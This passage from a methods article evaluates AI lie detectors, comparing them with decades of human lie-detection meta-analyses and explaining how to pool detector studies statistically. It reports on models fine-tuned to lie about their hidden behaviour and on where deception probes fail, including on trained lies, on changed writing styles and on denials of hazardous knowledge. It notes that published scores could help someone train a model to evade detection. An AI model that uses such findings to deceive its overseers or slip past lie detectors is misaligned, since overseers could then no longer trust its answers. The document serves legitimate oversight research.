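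If a study publishes each answer with its score and label, others can also correct its results when someone finds wrong labels, which they could not do from the AUROC alone. Suppose three lies score 9, 5 and 4, and three honest answers score 6, 3 and 2. There are nine ways to pair a lie with an honest answer, and the lie scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 0.78. If an audit later shows that the answer scoring 4 was honest, there are two lies and four honest answers. The lie then scores higher in seven of eight pairs, and the AUROC rises to 0.88.

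Scores would also help resolve inconsistencies within a paper. Cooney and colleagues write that the median balanced accuracy of their follow-up probe fell from 0.81 on prompted lies to 0.65 on trained ones. They say the 0.81 is for the corresponding base models, but they list results of 0.93 and 0.88 for those two models. The 0.81 may come from a different set of models. If the list is right, fine-tuning reduced the probe's accuracy by considerably more than they state in the text.

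The replication by Cooney and colleagues, which lowered a probe's recall from 96% to 73.2%, would also have been easier if the original study had reported the threshold and the score of each calibration answer. They could then have checked, without rebuilding the probe, whether it flagged 1% of those answers.

Cooney and colleagues have released their datasets, model organisms and trained detectors, but their announcement doesn't mention scores. Regenerating the scores would require running models with up to a trillion parameters and using the same judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI could change or withdraw. By contrast, four detectors scoring 5,000 answers from each of 31 models produce about 620,000 numbers, which fit in a small file. The STARD-AI checklist has items on the availability of data and code and on whether the test's outputs are stored and can be audited. Authors can satisfy these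 items without publishing every score, since they may state restrictions on reuse.

Researchers may have reasons not to release everything. Once the answers and labels are public, developers can tune detectors to them, and the text may end up in the training data of later models. In a contest such as Aletheia's Quest, releasing the hidden test sets before the final ranking would defeat their purpose. Some transcripts contain hazardous information or private conversations. Scores also show which lies a detector misses, and someone could use those lies to train a model to avoid detection. Withholding the scores does little to prevent this if the detector is public, because anyone can run it on their own examples.

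Most of these objections apply to the text of the answers rather than to the scores. Researchers could publish the scores and labels with coded identifiers but without the text, waiting until the end of a contest if necessary. Others could then recalculate every accuracy measure and interval, but they couldn't check a doubtful label or add a text-only baseline. For those purposes, researchers could share the transcripts with auditors who agree to keep them private.

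## How research on human lie detection pools its results

Psychologists have been combining studies of human lie detection for decades. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) is a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of the results of earlier studies. It covers 206 documents and 24,483 observers, and its main result is that observers trying to distinguish lies from truths were right about 54% of the time. In a typical experiment, 41 observers each judged 16 statements, each made by a different stranger. The statements lasted just under a minute, and half of them were lies.

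### Two kinds of review that disagreed

Earlier reviews had reached opposite conclusions, depending on how observers gave their answers. In some experiments, observers called each statement a lie or a truth. Kraut averaged ten such experiments in 1980 and found that observers were right 57% of the time, and Vrij found 56.6% in 39 later studies. Guessing gives 50%, so people seemed to be poor lie detectors.

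In other experiments, observers rated how honest each statement seemed. Reviewers of these studies used a standardised difference, *d*, which is the average rating of truths minus that of lies, all divided by a standard deviation. DePaulo, Zuckerman and Rosenthal found a median *d* of 0.86 in 16 early studies. Mattson and colleagues found an average of 1.07 in seven studies of deception in organisations, and Zuckerman and colleagues found 1.14 when observers could hear the speaker. By this measure, people seemed good at detecting lies, because these effects are large for social psychology. Among 474 research topics in the field, 0.86 would rank above about 85% and 1.14 above about 95%.

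To resolve the conflict, Bond and DePaulo collected both kinds of study and calculated several measures of accuracy. They searched databases and reference lists and wrote to researchers for papers, 73 of which were unpublished. They kept studies in English in which people aged 17 or over judged both lies and truths told by strangers, in real time. They excluded studies in which observers had training, a polygraph or another systematic aid, and studies in which speakers played an imaginary person. The 54% figure therefore describes quick, unaided judgments of strangers and doesn't cover longer investigations.

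Bond and DePaulo analyzed one result from each of 384 groups of observers. For groups that called statements lies or truths, they averaged the percentage of lies and the percentage of truths classified correctly, which is the same as balanced accuracy. The simple average over 292 groups was 54.0%, or 53.5% when more precise results were given more weight. In the 207 groups with separate results for truths and lies, observers correctly classified about 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

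People showed no more skill in the rating studies than in the lie-or-truth studies. The weighted average *d* for the ratings, across 107 groups, was 0.34, less than half of what the earlier reviews had found. When Bond and DePaulo converted the lie-or-truth results to the same scale, they got 0.41. The average over all groups was 0.39. They rank this above 60% of the 474 topics, although by the benchmarks they quote, 0.40 is larger than only half of them. Either way, the effect is of ordinary size for social psychology, and it corresponds to accuracy four percentage points above chance.

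### Why a *d* of 0.40 is not a d′ of 0.40

The two descriptions are compatible because *d* measures the advantage against differences between observers. The d′ used for AI detectors, by contrast, is scaled by the spread of scores for single answers. If we treat calling a statement a lie as flagging it, observers flag 47% of lies and 39% of truths, so

d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.47) − Φ⁻¹(0.39) = −0.08 + 0.28 = 0.20.

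The result is 0.23 with unrounded rates, and Bond and DePaulo's own average over the 207 groups is 0.24. A d′ of 0.20 corresponds to a best balanced accuracy of Φ(0.10), or 54%, which matches what they found. Mistaking their *d* of 0.40 for a d′ would give Φ(0.20), or 58%, which doubles the observers' advantage over guessing.

The size of *d* also depends on how many statements each observer judges. Suppose all observers are equally skilled and, on average, call 61% of truths and 53% of lies honest. Their individual results then differ only by chance, and they differ less when each observer judges more statements. The eight-point difference between truths and lies stays the same, but it is divided by a smaller standard deviation, so *d* is larger.

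| Statements per observer | Standard deviation between observers | *d* | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 truths, 2 lies | 35 points | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 8 truths, 8 lies | 17 points | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 32 truths, 32 lies | 9 points | 0.92 | 0.20 |

The middle row has the typical number of statements, and its *d* is close to the real average. In the last row, the same weak ability gives a *d* as large as those in the earlier reviews. Differences in the number of statements may therefore explain some of the high values, but the early reviews were also small, and Bond and DePaulo don't say which factor mattered more. Anyone comparing a standardised difference from a human study with one from an AI study should first check what the standard deviation measures. Percentages are safer to compare. Across the 207 groups, the percentage correct correlated with d′ at 0.988, so using it loses almost no information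 when nearly all studies use equal numbers of lies and truths.

### How much the results vary between studies

The results for single groups ranged from 31% to 73% correct. Much of this range is luck, because small groups who judge few statements give unreliable averages. Bond and DePaulo estimated how much by subtracting variances:

variance of true accuracy = observed variance − variance from sampling error.

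The observed variance in accuracy across studies was 37.3 (a standard deviation of 6.1 points), and sampling error accounted for 45% of it, or 16.9. That leaves 20.4, so true accuracy has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If true accuracies follow a bell curve, about 95% of comparable studies would have a true accuracy between 45% and 62%.

A plot of the results against the number of judgments is shaped like a funnel. Results from groups with few judgments vary widely, while those from groups with thousands lie close to the average. In the largest group, 54.3% of the 10,304 judgments were correct. Bond and DePaulo consider chance the most plausible explanation for the occasional results of around 70%.

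The 95% interval for the weighted average, 53.3% to 53.6%, is too narrow for a claim about lie detection in general because it leaves out the variation between studies, which alone would add about half a percentage point on each side. The groups are also not fully independent, because 13 of them judged the same set of speakers. If those speakers happened to be bad liars, all 13 results would be too high.

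Bond and DePaulo then looked for conditions that make lies easier to detect. They used experiments in which researchers had varied a condition, for example by showing the same recordings to police officers and students. They also compared the averages of all the groups with each condition to the averages of all the groups without it.

| Comparison | Difference in *d* within the same experiments | Average correct across all studies |
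|---|---|---|
| Picture only, compared with picture and sound | −0.44 | 50.5% and 54.0% |
| Speaker motivated to be believed, compared with not | +0.17 | 53.9% and 53.4% |
| Speaker had time to prepare, compared with not | −0.14 | 53.7% and 53.2% |
| Observer had seen the speaker before, compared with not | +0.24 | 54.2% and 53.4% |
| Expert observers, compared with others | −0.03 | 54.5% and 53.3% |

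Comparisons across studies and within studies both show that people can barely detect lies from silent video, and that having seen the speaker before helps somewhat. The two kinds of comparison give different results for the other conditions. Across all studies, people with relevant jobs, such as police officers and auditors, appear slightly better than others at detecting lies. This difference disappeared when experts and non-experts judged the same statements. It also disappeared across studies once the researchers adjusted for other conditions, so the experts had probably judged easier material. Prepared lies seemed very slightly easier to detect than unprepared ones across studies, but they were harder to detect in experiments that varied preparation.

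Comparisons of AI detectors tested on different material have the same problem. It took 20 direct comparisons to rule out the experts' apparent advantage, even though it was only 1.2 points.

### Truth bias and the share of lies

Observers were right about truths more often than about lies because they called most statements honest (57% in the simple average and 55% in the weighted one). The communication researcher Timothy Levine defines truth bias as the tendency to believe, or passively presume, that other people are honest whether or not they are. Bond and DePaulo suspect that this bias is stronger in daily life, since an experiment forces people to consider whether each statement is a lie.

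Truth bias varied more between studies than accuracy did, with a true standard deviation of 8.1 points compared with 4.5. In studies where observers caught more lies, they also tended to misjudge more truths. The correlation between the shares of lies and truths they judged correctly was −0.53. Bond and DePaulo conclude that studies differ mainly in how readily observers call something a lie, and much less in how well they tell lies from truths. Averaging the shares of lies caught would mix this readiness with the ability to tell the two apart, so a model for pooling the two error rates has to allow for the correlation between them.

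Because observers do better on truths, the percentage they get right depends on how many lies they hear. With the pooled rates and a share *b* of lies,

accuracy = *b* × 47% + (1 − *b*) × 61%.

This gives an accuracy of 60% when a tenth of the statements are lies, 54% when half are, and 48% when nine tenths are. Hee Sun Park and Levine proposed this straight-line relationship as a model of human lie detection. The formula is the same weighted average that applies to an AI detector. It becomes a theory about people by assuming that the two success rates stay the same when the share of lies changes. Bond and DePaulo point out that the rates may change, since people have some idea of where to expect lies.

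Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the model in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*). In all three, accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest statements, with an average correlation of 0.61. Whether the observers took part in the conversation or only watched it made no difference.

Supporters of a rival account, interpersonal deception theory, hold that people do notice whether someone is lying to them. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to one supporter, Burgoon, describes the disagreement. In the Park-Levine model, truth bias makes people insensitive to lies, so the share of lies affects accuracy whether or not they are talking with the speaker. Under interpersonal deception theory, conversation changes this effect. The line relating accuracy to the share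 of lies has a slope equal to the gap between the success rates for truths and lies, so it would be flatter if people in a conversation caught more lies without misjudging more truths. Participants and onlookers gave similar results, which favours the Park-Levine model, at least for the kind of task in those experiments.

*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis using truth-default theory, Levine's view that people presume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. It focuses on truth bias, the resulting gap between accuracy for truths and for lies, and the implications of testing people with half lies and half truths. In the meta-analysis, 343 of the 384 groups heard equal numbers of each, so the 54% accuracy applies to settings where half the statements are lies. If 5% were lies and the pooled rates for truths and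 lies still held, accuracy would be 60%. Someone who believed everything would then be right 95% of the time, so presuming honesty is sensible where lies are rare.

Researchers also disagree about where truth bias comes from. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street (2024) compare truth-default theory with an account in which people weigh all the available information by how informative it seems. In truth-default theory, people believe what they hear unless a trigger interrupts that belief. In the other account, people use the same process to judge a statement true or a lie, so good evidence that most speakers in a setting lie should be enough for them to judge most statements there to be lies. The formula above would then fail in that setting, because observers would catch more lies and misjudge more truths.

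### An AI observer with the opposite bias

In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) replaced human observers with Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. In 12 studies, they gave the model a series of invented identities and had it judge whether people in recordings were lying. In one of these studies, it correctly identified 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*. The table compares these figures with Bond and DePaulo's pooled rates for people.

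| | Human observers | AI personas in one study |
|---|---|---|
| Lies called lies | 47% | 85.8% |
| Truths called truths | 61% | 19.5% |
| d′ | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy if 10% of statements are lies | 60% | 26% |
| Accuracy if 50% are lies | 54% | 53% |
| Accuracy if 90% are lies | 48% | 79% |

The personas caught far more lies than people do because they called most speakers liars. By d′, they were no better than people at telling lies from truths. A press release could make them look like excellent lie detectors by quoting only the 85.8%, or hopeless ones by quoting only the 26%. The close match in d′ is partly coincidence, since the human column comes from many experiments and the AI column from one.

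The bias also changed with the subject of the recordings. When speakers described their feelings about friends, the model called 71.7% of statements honest and was most accurate, at 57.7%. In interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, the model's accuracy was 15.9% when the share of lies was realistic, presumably because it called most honest speakers liars. Neuroscience News reports more than 19,000 AI participants, but they were all the same model with different identities, so the size of the sample adds almost no information about other models.

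### Skill, luck and exaggerated cues

Some observers in these experiments do much better than others, and researchers have wondered whether a few people have a special talent. In 2008, Bond and DePaulo examined how much of this apparent difference in skill is measurement error. According to the summary in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011), the 2008 study found that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect deceit.

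Each observer judges so few statements that luck alone can produce high scores. If everyone has a true accuracy of 54%, luck gives scores on 16 statements a standard deviation of about 12.5 points. About 7% of observers will then get at least 12 of the 16 right, or about three in a group of 41. To estimate how much true accuracy varies between observers, researchers can subtract the variance due to luck from the observed variance, as they do for whole studies. If the observed scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, the true standard deviation would be √(13² − 12.5²), or only 3.6 points. Someone who scored 75% would then probably score much closer to 54% on a second test.

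Hartwig and Bond also tested whether observers do so badly because they look for the wrong signs or because the signs are too weak to be of much use. They compared the behaviours that go with lying with those that make observers suspect a lie, and found considerable overlap, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in two analyses. For example, liars tend to give fewer details, and observers are more suspicious of people who do so. But the correlation between lying and amount of detail is only −0.20, so even an observer who used this sign perfectly would often be wrong. People say they watch for liars who avoid eye contact, but eye contact has little to do with their verdicts. Hartwig and Bond conclude that observers rarely rely on the wrong signs and are limited mainly by how weak the signs are.

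Even the published strength of these signs may be too high. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), Luke used data from earlier studies and computer simulations to argue that publication bias, small numbers of estimates and low statistical power may have greatly inflated many of them. Suppose, for example, that liars and truth-tellers differ on some behaviour by a true *d* of 0.10, and each experiment has 20 of each. A result is then statistically significant only if the observed *d* is above about 0.64. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate in the expected direction is at least six times too large, and averaging those estimates doesn't remove the bias.

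Bond and DePaulo's accuracy figure seems less affected. The weighted average was 53.2% in published studies and 53.8% in unpublished ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bond and DePaulo could check this only because they had collected the unpublished studies.

A combination of signs can also fail on new cases. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues studied public appeals in which the speaker might be the murderer. They found that a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative language together predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy. The findings didn't hold up when she tested them on new appeals. The fine-tuned AI detectors of Hopkins and colleagues had similar trouble with new kinds of lie.

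### What carries over to AI detectors

The arithmetic of base rates applies to an AI detector without psychological assumptions. If a detector scores each answer separately, earlier answers don't affect its scores, so its two error rates stay the same when the proportion of lies changes, as long as the lies and the honest answers are of the same kinds as before. The correction for sampling error also applies, but it is usually smaller. The standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points for a detector tested on 400 answers, compared with at most 12.5 for a person who judged 16 statements.

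Truth bias is a much smaller problem for a detector that outputs a score, because its user can change the threshold. If the AI personas had given scores as well as verdicts, someone could have raised the threshold so that they flagged fewer honest speakers. Their accuracy was 26% when a tenth of the statements were lies, and a higher threshold could have more than doubled it without making them better at telling lies from truths.

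Low human accuracy is also a poor guide to how well AI detectors can do, because a judge or a probe may have better evidence than the human observers, who judged a stranger from a minute of behaviour and could not check the facts. Bond and DePaulo similarly note that people say they usually discover lies in daily life days or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else.

The biggest difference between human studies and tests of AI detectors is how much their results vary. Sampling error explained 45% of the variation between human studies, and the rest was small enough for a single average to be informative. In the Aletheia's Quest contest, the follow-up probe's AUROC ranged from 0.479 to 0.989 across three families of subject model. Even if each family had supplied only 400 answers, sampling error would explain less than 1% of that variation.

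Researchers who study AI detectors can also run an old detector on new answers, if they have the code and the necessary access. Where that is possible, testing two detectors on the same answers is better than adjusting for the differences between two published studies. Bond and DePaulo didn't have this option, because the observers in a 1941 experiment can't judge the recordings from a 2005 one.

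## Comparing and pooling studies of AI detectors

Researchers who want to compare two detectors can't always run both on the same answers, because they may lack the code, access to the subject model's activations, or enough computing power. They then have to compare published figures. Earlier sections showed that the measure, the threshold and the share of lies must match. The two studies must also have used similar lies, similar subject models and the same version of the detector, because differences in these can change a score more than differences in detector quality do.

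### Prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on lies produced by prompting and lies produced by fine-tuning. The table gives balanced accuracy. The two Qwen models in the third column are the ones the researchers later fine-tuned to lie.

| Detector | Prompted lies, median in the text | Prompted lies, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B | Trained lies, median of 13 models |
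|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.95 and 0.84 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.93 and 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.76 and 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | Not given | 0.97 and 0.95 | 0.82 |

The linear probe scores 0.85 on prompted lies but just 0.52 on trained lies, where the "did you lie?" probe scores 0.65. If one paper reported only the 0.85 and another only the 0.65, a reader would probably prefer the linear probe. The judge did best on trained lies, but it too scored lower on them than on prompted lies from the same two Qwen models. The way the researchers verified the trained lies also favours the judge, as explained earlier.

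The subject of the lies also changed, from trivia in the prompted lies to the model's own hidden behaviour in the trained ones, so training doesn't explain the whole drop. As mentioned earlier, the linear probe and the unrelated questions were near chance on the user's gender even when a prompt rather than fine-tuning gave the model the secret. AUROC fell less on trained lies, from 0.91 to 0.75 for the linear probe and from 0.93 to 0.62 for the unrelated questions, so unsuitable thresholds also contributed.

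### The subject model and the version of the detector

Detectors tend to do better on more capable models, at least when the lies are prompted. Cooney and colleagues compared detectors' balanced accuracy on 31 open models with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several capability tests. The rank correlation was between 0.41 and 0.71, depending on the detector. The linear probe averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.88 on the 11 models that scored at least 40 on the index and 0.79 on the 10 that scored below 20. A new detector tested on recent models may therefore look better than an older one tested on older models, even if the two are equally good.

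Capability doesn't predict the result for a single model very well. Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B are the same size and score 42 and 46 on the index, but the linear probe scored 0.95 on one and 0.84 on the other.

The probe's training data also matters. Cooney and colleagues trained another version of the linear probe on more varied examples of honest and dishonest instructions. The new version scored lower than the original on Qwen 3.5 27B (0.82 against 0.95) but higher on Qwen 3.6 27B (0.92 against 0.84). A study that used only one of these models could have found either version clearly better, depending on the model. Across all the models, the median score was 0.84 for the original version and 0.81 for the new one.

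### Writing style

Kumar tested whether probes still work when the subject model changes its style. The probes learned from four Gemma 3 models' answers to 1,000 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give false answers. On new questions of this kind, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate, poet and robot, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. The average AUROC fell to 0.65 for the 1B model, 0.76 for the 4B, 0.61 for the 12B and 0.49 for the 27B.

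In a further experiment, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on all eight. The table shows the average AUROCs for the 27B model.

| Training data | Layer | Four styles added to training | Four other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 27 | 0.486 | 0.485 |
| Plain answers only | 34 | 0.914 | 0.921 |
| Plain answers and four styles | 34 | 1.000 | 0.983 |

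Kumar concludes that the probes failed because their training data was too narrow. But the second experiment also used a different layer, and with that change the score of the probe trained only on plain answers rose by 0.44 on the four unfamiliar styles. Varied training data added only 0.06. The layer may not explain all of the 0.44, since the 4B model's plain probe also improved between the two experiments, from 0.76 to 0.91, and Kumar gives no reason for that. The results still show that a probe can score almost perfectly on plain text and do poorly on text in another style.

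However, they may not apply to spontaneous lies. Of the supposedly deceptive plain answers, 29% to 41% were correct despite the instruction to lie. The probes scored these answers just like successful lies, so they were probably detecting the instruction.

### Kinds of lie and scores below chance

During the Aletheia's Quest contest, EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes. Many did well on the development data but scored at or below chance on the leaderboard's test sets. Every probe that the team rechecked after the contest scored below chance on at least one dataset and very well on others.

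A probe's scores can even reverse direction between datasets for the same family of subject models. The contest's baseline "did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 0.338 on Gemma's answers in one validation set and 0.705 in the other, so higher scores tended to indicate honesty in the first set and lying in the second. The average, 0.52, is close to chance and hides the fact that the scores carry some information about lying in both sets.

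*Beyond Liars' Bench* examines more systematically how the kind of lie affects detection. It trains its main probes to distinguish fabrications from truthful answers, then tests them on four kinds of lie told by Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The table shows the AUROC of a logistic regression probe at two depths in the model.

| Kind of lie in the test | Layer at 20% of depth | Layer at 66% of depth |
|---|---|---|
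| False claims about what the model is, such as claiming to be human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| False denials of knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| False denials of hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 |

On the false denials of hazardous knowledge, five probe designs had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 at both depths, so the reversal is not specific to logistic regression. The activations do contain a usable signal, since a probe trained on half of these denials, using activations from a follow-up question, scored about 0.95 on the other half.

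The researchers also trained separate probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. The best type to train on depended on the test set and the depth. For example, at the shallower depth, probes trained on exaggerations did best on claims about identity, and probes trained on omissions did best on denials of hazardous knowledge. Training on a mixture of all three types was never best. The comparison used only one subject model and no significance tests, so the exact order of the types is uncertain.

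The same change of test can also affect accuracy differently for models of different sizes. Kumar's probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.753 on MASK lies from the 12B model but 0.147, which is below chance, on those from the 27B model. Fine-tuned judges also lose accuracy on unfamiliar lies, but Hopkins and colleagues' judges stayed above chance.

Reviewers should record a score of 0.13 as it is rather than reverse it to 0.87, because a user of the detector wouldn't know in advance when to reverse the scores.

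### Collecting the studies and their counts

Medical researchers have an established procedure for combining studies of diagnostic tests. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes a handbook on it. The chapters cover the steps in order: defining the question, finding studies, collecting their data, assessing their quality and analysing the results.

Reviewers comparing studies of AI detectors should start with a question that specifies the detector, the subject models, the kind of lie and the evidence that the models believed their statements to be false. "How accurate are deception probes?" is too broad. With a question like "How well do linear probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions detect trained lies in open models with at least 20 billion parameters?", reviewers can decide which studies to include. They should settle the question before looking at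 the results, or they may choose limits that favour a particular answer.

Reviewers need four counts from each study: lies flagged, lies missed, honest answers flagged and honest answers passed. Under PRISMA-DTA, a checklist for reporting reviews of diagnostic accuracy, reviewers should publish these counts for every study and threshold. If a paper doesn't give the counts, reviewers can calculate them from recall, the false positive rate and the numbers of lies and honest answers. Balanced accuracy alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show how the errors divide between lies and honest answers.

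Some papers give only AUROC. Reviewers should ask the authors for the counts or for the score of each answer. If the paper plots the full curve, reviewers can read off the recall at a chosen false positive rate and calculate approximate counts. Otherwise, they should leave the study out of the analysis of recall and false positives and report its AUROC separately. The bell-curve formulas could convert an AUROC into a recall at, say, 1% false positives, but the analysis would then treat a figure that depends on an assumption as if it were data. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI systems that look for disease around tooth roots in scans, pools only the seven studies with complete counts and describes the AUROC results without pooling them.

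Reviewers also judge how far they can trust each study. In *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2022) divide this into two questions. A study has a high risk of bias if its design or conduct could have distorted its result. It has poor applicability if the result may be correct but answers a different question from the review's. The usual tool, QUADAS-2, covers four areas, which translate to detector studies as follows.

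| Area in QUADAS-2 | What to ask of a detector study |
|---|---|
| Selection of patients | Did the researchers leave out answers that were hard to classify? |
| Index test | Did they fix the detector and its threshold before seeing the test results? |
| Reference standard | Did they check that the model believed the opposite of what it said? |
| Flow and timing | Did every selected answer get a label and a score, by the same procedure? |

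Kumar's factual data would have a high risk of bias in the reference standard, because up to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive are correct. The risk on Cooney and colleagues' trained lies is higher for the judge than for the probes, because the judge reads the reasoning that confirmed the lies. Reviewers should therefore rate each detector's result separately, even within one paper.

### The bivariate model

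Averaging recall and the false positive rate separately across studies can underrate a detector when the studies use different thresholds. Suppose one study reports 90% recall at a 30% false positive rate, and another reports 50% recall at a 4% false positive rate. Both results correspond to a d′ of about 1.8. The averages, 70% and 17%, correspond to a d′ of about 1.5, which is lower than in either study.

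The standard method, the bivariate random-effects model, analyses recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, together with specificity, the share of honest answers that the detector passes. It converts both to logits. The logit of a proportion *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so a normal distribution fits them better than it fits percentages. In the example, averaging the logits and converting back gives 75% recall and 12% false positives, for a d′ of about 1.9.

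The model has two levels. Within study *i*, which has *n*₁ lies and *n*₀ honest answers, the counts vary by chance around the study's true recall *R* and true specificity *S*:

lies flagged ~ Binomial(*n*₁, *R*)

honest answers passed ~ Binomial(*n*₀, *S*).

Across studies, the logits of *R* and *S* follow a joint normal distribution. *Performance of methods for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy with few studies* lists the distribution's five parameters. The last column of the table shows their values in the dental review, which covers 1,214 units with disease and 3,065 without.

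| Parameter | Meaning | Dental review |
|---|---|---|
| μ for recall | Average logit of recall | 2.01, or 88.2% |
| μ for specificity | Average logit of specificity | 1.74, or 85.1% |
| τ² for recall | Variance of true recall between studies, in logits | 0.84 |
| τ² for specificity | Variance of true specificity between studies, in logits | 0.80 |
| ρ | Correlation between the two across studies | 0.62 |

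The correlation between the two rates, ρ, helps explain why studies differ. If studies use equally good detectors with different thresholds, ρ is negative, because a lower threshold catches more lies but also wrongly flags more honest answers. *Neuropsychological Measures that Predict Progression from Mild Cognitive Impairment*, another medical review, gives this as a reason for analysing the two rates together. A positive ρ, as in the dental review, means some studies did better on both rates, perhaps because their cases were easier or their systems were better. In the human experiments that Bond and DePaulo pooled, the correlation was −0.53, which is consistent with differing thresholds.

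Reviewers can add the kind of lie to the model as a covariate, an extra variable that shifts the averages. Using the general form in *Latent class bivariate model for the meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the equation for recall becomes

logit(*R*) = α₀ + α₁ × (1 for trained lies, 0 for prompted lies) + study's own deviation.

Here α₁ is the average difference in the logit of recall between trained and prompted lies. Specificity has its own equation. This version of the model assumes that results vary between studies by the same amount for both kinds of lie. That may be wrong, so separate models are better when there are enough studies of each kind. *Code for undertaking meta-analysis* (Takwoingi, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2023) provides programs for fitting the bivariate model.

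Five parameters are hard to estimate from a few studies. With only four or five studies, the estimate of ρ will often be close to −1 or 1 by chance, or the software may fail to find a solution. Reviewers can then set ρ to zero and model each rate separately. With two or three studies, it is better to list the results without pooling them.

If thresholds vary widely, the average recall and specificity may not correspond to any threshold anyone would use. Reviewers can then estimate a summary curve of recall against the false positive rate. The usual model for this is mathematically equivalent to the bivariate model when there are no covariates.

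### Results that share a study or a test set

The model treats every result as independent evidence, but detector papers often report results for one detector on many subject models. Suppose a review finds one paper with 32 results that average 0.84, and three papers with one result each (0.60, 0.65 and 0.70). The average of all 35 results is 0.82, while the average of the four papers' means is 0.70. If the first paper used unusually easy lies, 0.82 is badly misleading.

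The simplest remedy is to take one result from each paper by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the median across the paper's models. Reviewers can also keep all the results and use a three-level statistical model, which estimates the variation between results within a paper separately from the variation between papers. The dental review includes both kinds of analysis.

Neither remedy helps when several papers use the same test set, as many do with Liars' Bench, because a flaw in the set would bias all their results in the same direction. Reviewers can repeat the analysis without those papers and see how much the result changes. They can do the same for papers that share a widely used subject model, such as Llama 3.3 70B.

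### Prediction intervals, with a worked example

A confidence interval shows how precisely reviewers know the average result. A prediction interval shows where the result of a new study is likely to fall. It is wider because it includes the differences between studies, which don't shrink as more studies appear. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, recommend prediction intervals for showing how much results vary. On the logit scale, an approximate 95% prediction interval is

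μ ± 1.96 × √(τ² + (standard error of μ)²).

In the dental review, the 95% confidence interval for average sensitivity is 77.6% to 94.2%, which implies a standard error of about 0.39 in logits. The prediction interval is then 2.01 ± 1.96 × √(0.84 + 0.39²), or roughly 51% to 98%. A dentist who relied on the average of 88% could get a system that misses a third of the lesions. With only seven studies, τ² is uncertain, so the prediction interval should be wider still.

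Cooney and colleagues report each detector's balanced accuracy on prompted lies for up to 32 models. They don't give the four counts, so the bivariate model is out of reach, but balanced accuracy can be pooled by itself. For the linear probe, the 32 results have a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.074. With 32 results, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.04 instead of 1.96, so

confidence interval for the mean = 0.839 ± 2.04 × 0.074/√32 = 0.81 to 0.87

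prediction interval for a new model = 0.839 ± 2.04 × 0.074 × √(1 + 1/32) = 0.68 to 0.99.

The table gives the same calculations for all four detectors. The judge's row leaves out the four models that write no separate reasoning.

| Detector | Models | Mean | Confidence interval | Prediction interval | Median on trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 32 | 0.84 | 0.81 to 0.87 | 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.52 |
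| "Did you lie?" probe | 32 | 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.83 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 29 | 0.82 | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.71 to 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | 28 | 0.94 | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.82 to 1.05 | 0.82 |

The linear probe's median on trained lies, 0.52, is outside both of its intervals, so predicting its accuracy on trained lies from the results on prompted lies would give the wrong answer even after allowing for differences between models. The "did you lie?" probe's median, 0.65, is just inside its prediction interval, but that interval is for one new model. By the same calculation, a single model would score 0.65 or less only about 3% of the time. If trained lies were as easy to detect as prompted ones, it would therefore be very surprising for about half of 13 models to score that low. The 13 models come from only two base models, but the probe scored well above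 its average on both.

The judge's upper limit of 1.05 is impossible. Calculating the intervals on the logit scale avoids this problem and changes the linear probe's prediction interval to 0.63–0.95. The trained-lie median is still outside that interval.

Sampling error explains little of the variation in the linear probe's results. Even if the roughly 5,000 answers per model carried only as much information as 400 independent ones, each result would have a standard error of about 0.018, which accounts for about 6% of the variance. The models are not independent either, since 11 of the 32 are Qwen models and seven are Gemma models. Averaging within each of the nine families first gives a confidence interval of 0.80 to 0.87, so this dependence matters little here. More seriously, every model was tested with the same 128 system prompts. If those prompts produce lies that are unusually easy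 to detect, all the results are too high, and neither interval reflects this.

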